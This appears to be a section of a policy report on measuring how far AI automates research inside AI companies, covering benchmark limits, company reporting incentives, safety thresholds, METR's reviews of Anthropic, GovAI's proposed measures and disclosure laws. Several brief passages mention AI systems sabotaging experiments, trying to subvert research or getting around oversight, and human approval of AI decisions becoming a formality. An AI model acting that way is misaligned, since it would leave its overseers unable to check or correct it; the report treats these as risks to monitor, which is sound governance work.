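METR's judgement and AECI both cover well-specified tasks. Models are nearing the maximum scores on the benchmarks behind AECI, which makes further progress harder to measure. METR also warns that developers may have fitted their models to such tests.

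A later set of METR tests, reported by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, suggests that progress has been slower on longer, more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of them useful. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, but benchmark scores would not reveal that AI was bad at it.

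*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a broader version of this criticism, using data on how AI performs in everyday work at OpenAI and Google. Naam uses benchmark scores to estimate the length of task that a model should complete 80% of the time, then compares the estimates with the companies' own records. The estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. METR's 1.9 is a change in pace, not a level, and concerns a different company, so these gaps don't refute it. But Naam also finds that the length of task in OpenAI's records grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted, which is relevant to pace.

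If Naam is right, Amdahl's law becomes more important as AI improves. Suppose AI gets better twice as fast at the 80% of research that is easy to check and no better at the 20% that depends on judgement. Research would accelerate quickly at first, but the total speed-up would level off below fivefold. Benchmark scores could keep accelerating for some time after that limit had begun to hold back research.

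## Checking company figures and requiring them

Most evidence about automation inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. They choose what to measure, when to publish it and what to leave out, and they have reasons both to overstate and to understate the figures.

### Why companies might exaggerate or understate

A high figure is good advertising for an AI company. Customers may expect an AI that does most of its developer's coding to do most of theirs, and researchers may want to work where the tools are best. Chan and colleagues expect companies that do well on tests of AI research skills to publish the results for marketing and recruitment, and warn that weak results could go unreported.

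Chan and colleagues think some companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention. Companies also have reason to withhold a breakdown of their computing power, which would show competitors how much they have and how productively they use it. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing even how much computing power they used for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training a model.

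Some trials would give a company an awkward result either way. If people and AI together did much better research than AI alone, that would undercut the company's claims about autonomous agents. If AI did better alone, the public might worry about unemployment or an intelligence explosion.

High figures can also support a political argument. In September 2026, OpenAI published its account of research acceleration. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay at the same time. He warned that faster progress was creating new dangers, and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Evidence of rapid acceleration makes both requests more persuasive. That is a reason to ask which other figures OpenAI could have published, even if the ones it did publish are correct.

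Some independent evidence supports the broad picture. Toner and colleagues write that private conversations, including some at their July 2025 workshop, confirmed that heavy use of AI at the leading companies was "not merely marketing hype". This supports claims about how heavily the companies use AI much more than claims about AI's share of the work.

A company may also describe the same facts differently to different audiences. Anthropic's public August report ruled out a doubling of its pace more firmly than the private version did. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In early November, Anthropic filed the document that US companies must publish before selling shares. Cotra quotes the filing, which states that the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.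 Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so a company has good reason to mention a risk it might play down elsewhere. The wording is also cautious enough that the company could defend it whatever happens.

### How thresholds raise the stakes

Several companies have written AI R&D automation into their safety policies, so measurements of it can change what the companies are supposed to do. Google DeepMind's policy recommends high security for models that could significantly speed up AI development. OpenAI's policy sets a "High" threshold for models that, compared with how its researchers worked in 2024, help each of them as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. Anthropic's threshold depends on how fast its models improve.

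These thresholds use different units, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. For example, OpenAI's announcement of an automated "research intern" doesn't by itself imply that the company has reached its "High" threshold, because an intern ranks below a mid-career engineer. But thousands of interns working all night might help a researcher more than one engineer would, and the job titles aren't enough to tell whether they do.

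Small changes in wording can move a threshold substantially. Chan and colleagues quote an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. The version in force since July 2026 instead uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Suppose a capability index rose by 10 points a year on average from 2018 to 2024, and by 14 a year during its fastest sustained stretch. The old wording would set the threshold at 20 points a year and the new wording at 28, so a company improving at 24 points a year would have crossed only the old threshold.

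The policy's other condition is that AI plausibly caused the speed-up. This makes sense because a company that only bought more chips hasn't automated anything, but it also gives the company more to interpret. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the thresholds have changed from simple statements to more detailed ones, and complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections in its August report without changing its conclusions.

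The company decides for itself whether it has crossed its threshold. Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra, after reading the policy and METR's assessment, thinks it already has. When the measured pace is this close to the threshold, a company can defend either answer, and can get the one it prefers through its choice of baseline, benchmark or rounding rule. Publishing those choices before calculating the result would make this much harder.

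### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on R&D automation twice. The first review covered the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had framed them poorly. METR also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

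METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. In a small survey, a single answer can noticeably change the conclusion. Suppose a company asks 16 researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague. Fifteen say no, one leaves the question blank, and the company reports that none of the 16 said yes. Even if all 16 had said no, up to 17% of all staff could still believe that the model could do it, at 95% confidence. If the missing person would have said yes, the limit rises to 26%. A larger sample would reduce both the uncertainty and the effect of one missing answer. METR recommended a larger sample, along with better framing and more finely graded answers.

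A more basic objection was that Anthropic's argument did not account for how AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. A survey about whether AI can replace a researcher would miss this speedup, because everyone could truthfully answer no even if AI made them several times as fast.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. An outside reviewer who reported only whether the company's conclusion was right would have hidden the weakness of the company's argument.

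The second review, in November, covered the R&D section of the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had by 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is only useful if models cross it while the risk is still low and there is time to prepare.

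METR's access to evidence, and its control over what it published, varied a lot within a few months. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days, such as a low-budget version of the nanoGPT speedrun. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. It covered another part of that report, about models acting against their developers' intentions.

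| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September | Information from Anthropic and a few METR tests | Could edit METR's draft, with METR approving the final text |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Review of the R&D section, November | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact, but METR could disclose that it had |

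METR had more access and far better evidence in November than for its October review, but the public didn't see more as a result. The October review appeared without redactions, whereas in November METR could show readers only a minority of the evidence that had persuaded it. The right to disclose that redactions exist is therefore valuable, because readers at least know that they are relying on METR's judgement.

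### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic plans to make this kind of access permanent. In its September measurements, it says it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of research that AI leads.

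Embedded evaluators could check things that a visiting reviewer can't. They could pick their own sample of agent sessions, rate them and compare the results with Claude's ratings. They could also see whether researchers read the agent work they officially approve. Having several organisations do this would help, since two teams could reach different conclusions from the same data and publish both.

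The weak point is that evaluators depend on the company they evaluate. If it can choose them, end their access and redact their reports, they have reason to stay on good terms with it. One remedy would be to send the unredacted report to a government body that can keep commercial secrets, and publish the redacted version with that body's statement on whether the redactions change the conclusions.

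### GovAI's 14 measures

Outside evaluators also need to know what to collect. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed 14 measures in four groups. They judged how feasible each one is to collect and how sensitive the information would be.

They recommend four measures as candidates for confidential reporting to governments and suggest that some data should go only to auditors or key officials, but they don't assign every measure to an audience. The last column below follows their recommendation for governments. The other audiences listed there are inferences based on how sensitive the data is.

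| Type | Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Scores on AI research tasks | High | Low | Public |
| Experiment | AI compared with people and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate | Public |
| Experiment | Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Auditors |
| Experiment | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate | Public |
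| Experiment | Gains in computing efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Public |
| Survey | Staff views on use and productivity | High | Low | Public |
| Survey | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Governments |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Public |
| Operations | Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Auditors |
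| Operations | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Governments |
| Organisation | Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Auditors |
| Organisation | Division of computing power | Moderate to high | High | Governments |
| Organisation | Capital share of R&D spending | High | Moderate | Governments |
| Organisation | What AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Auditors |

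The two least sensitive measures, test scores and staff surveys, are also among the weakest evidence of how much research AI does. If publication were voluntary, companies would probably publish plenty of both. The survey of high-stakes decisions would show whether AI had begun to influence which models a company trains, but few companies would want to publish it.

A change in any one measure has at least one innocent explanation, so Chan and colleagues recommend combining them. Suppose a company's permission list requires a person to approve every large training run. A survey shows that people accepted the AI's recommendation without significant changes in 19 of the last 20 cases, and time records show that they spent an average of four minutes on each. The permission list alone would suggest that people make these decisions, and the survey results alone might just mean that the AI gives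 good advice. Combined with the time records, they suggest that human approval has become a formality.

Even the full set of measures would not cover some risks. Many lag behind automation, and Chan and colleagues warn that they could also miss a turning point. If setting the direction of research were the last job left to people, automating it could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the figures. A law that applied only once AI did, say, 90% of the work could therefore take effect too early at one company and too late at another.

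Companies would collect most of the data themselves, so Chan and colleagues suggest paying outside organisations to gather it with standard methods. For staff surveys, this would address much of METR's criticism, because the outside organisation could word the questions, choose the sample and decide how to treat blank answers. It wouldn't need to see any secret research.

### What policymakers could require

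Toner and colleagues at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, argue for government involvement because a dramatic acceleration could come as a surprise. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so it could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems were used outside the company.

Toner and colleagues group the evidence worth collecting into general measures of AI capability, benchmarks for AI research tasks, and signs of automation inside companies. Outsiders can produce much of the first two kinds. Companies alone have most of the third, so disclosure rules would add the most there. Toner and colleagues want policymakers to support collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones.

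At the time of the CSET report in January 2026, the early laws on frontier AI did not focus on these indicators. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest. It requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default. These requirements cover even models that nobody outside the company can use yet, but a developer could comply without saying what share of its research AI carries out.

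New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, focuses on published safety protocols and prompt reports of serious incidents. Under a law of this kind, a company might have to report an agent that sabotaged an experiment, but it would not have to report one that took over a whole research team's work without incident.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose some information about the computing power used to train the models it covers. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies it lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider when assessing risks. Besides knowing whether a model has this ability, a forecaster needs to know how much AI research the developer has let it do.

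In September 2026, OpenAI called for laws that would require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It promised to keep publishing "even without such a requirement", which suggests that neither Congress nor any state had yet imposed one on it. OpenAI also wants room to protect security and proprietary information, which is reasonable, but companies could use that exception to avoid the requirement. A useful law would have to specify a minimum that companies must publish.

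A legal duty to report would require every company to keep publishing its figures, even when they were unflattering. But if reporting high automation also brought stricter rules, companies would have more reason to classify AI-led work as merely AI-assisted. Reporting and regulation may therefore work better if they don't both depend on the same number.

### A minimal record that journals and companies could share

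Journals and companies collect different data, so nobody can compare automation in published research with automation inside AI companies. A common record with four fields would be enough to make that comparison.

| Field | What it contains | Example from a paper | Example from a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One of six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate | Run: 40 training experiments | Run: monitoring a training run |
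| Automation level | A rating from 0 to 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Human checking | Who checked, and how much of the work | Lind reran 5 of the 40 | The engineer on duty reviewed 2 of 9 restarts |
| Evidence kept | Which records exist and who holds them | Agent logs, in a university archive | Agent logs, open to outside evaluators |

OpenAI has already used Epoch AI's six phases, and Anthropic uses matching levels. The phases are broad enough for most experimental sciences, and most CRediT roles fit them fairly easily. Conceptualization is mainly deciding, Software is building, Investigation is running, and the two writing roles are communicating. Companies could keep a more detailed task list internally and combine the tasks into the six phases for publication.

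A paper would include one line for each phase that applies. A company would keep one line for each piece of work it samples and publish monthly totals showing how much work in each phase fell at each level from 0 to 5. It would also publish how it weighted the work. Publishing all six levels would prevent a company from choosing the cut-off that looks best.

The simplest way for a company to game its figures is to skew the ratings. Suppose outside evaluators re-rate a random 200 of its records and disagree with 30. Some honest disagreement is unavoidable, but it should go in both directions about equally. If the company's rating was too low in 25 cases and too high in only 5, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about once in 3,000 audits. The split might also arise because the evaluators are more generous raters than the company, so the same team should rate work from several companies.

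A company could also leave work out of its records. Evaluators should therefore sample from agent sessions and merged code, then check whether each item has a record. More subtly, a company could add an approval button to make Level 4 work look like Level 3. The checking field can expose this. For example, a note that an engineer approved 480 of 480 proposals without changing any would show that the approval step had little effect. Researchers could also invent the checks they report in papers, but a claim such as "reran 5 of the 40" is specific enough to test against the logs.

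Managers could use the records of AI use to judge which employees rely too much or too little on AI. Staff who expected this would answer less truthfully, so the company's published totals should name no one and leave out very small teams. Papers can name people, because their authors already accept public responsibility for the work. In both cases, the logs should be open only to an auditor. Whoever holds them could publish a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited them.

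Figures for the six phases reveal little about a company's methods, although rivals might infer from a sudden rise in one phase that a large project had begun. Publishing the figures several months late would reduce this problem. Chan and colleagues also suggest industry-wide totals, which protect companies only if enough of them take part. If only two companies published their total, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's.

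A worse drawback for forecasters is that an average can hide one company far ahead of the others. Three companies in which AI leads 10%, 10% and 70% of the research have the same average as three at 30%, but a runaway acceleration is much more likely at the company with 70%. Governments should therefore receive each company's figures, and the public should see at least the average and the highest figure, even without the name of the company that reported it.

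If each line took two minutes, a paper with all six would take its authors 12 minutes. Across the 19,525 submissions ICLR received for 2026, that would add up to about 3,900 hours. ICLR already asks about tasks, so it would mainly have to add questions about the level, the checking and the evidence.

A company could have a model draft the records and pay people to audit them. At 15 minutes each, 200 audits a month would take 50 hours, or 600 hours a year. METR's assessment of Anthropic took roughly 1,100 hours of staff time, though the audits would cover a much narrower question. Some work also leaves no evidence to audit. If three people settle on a research direction over lunch, the company should be able to write "none" under "evidence kept" without penalty.
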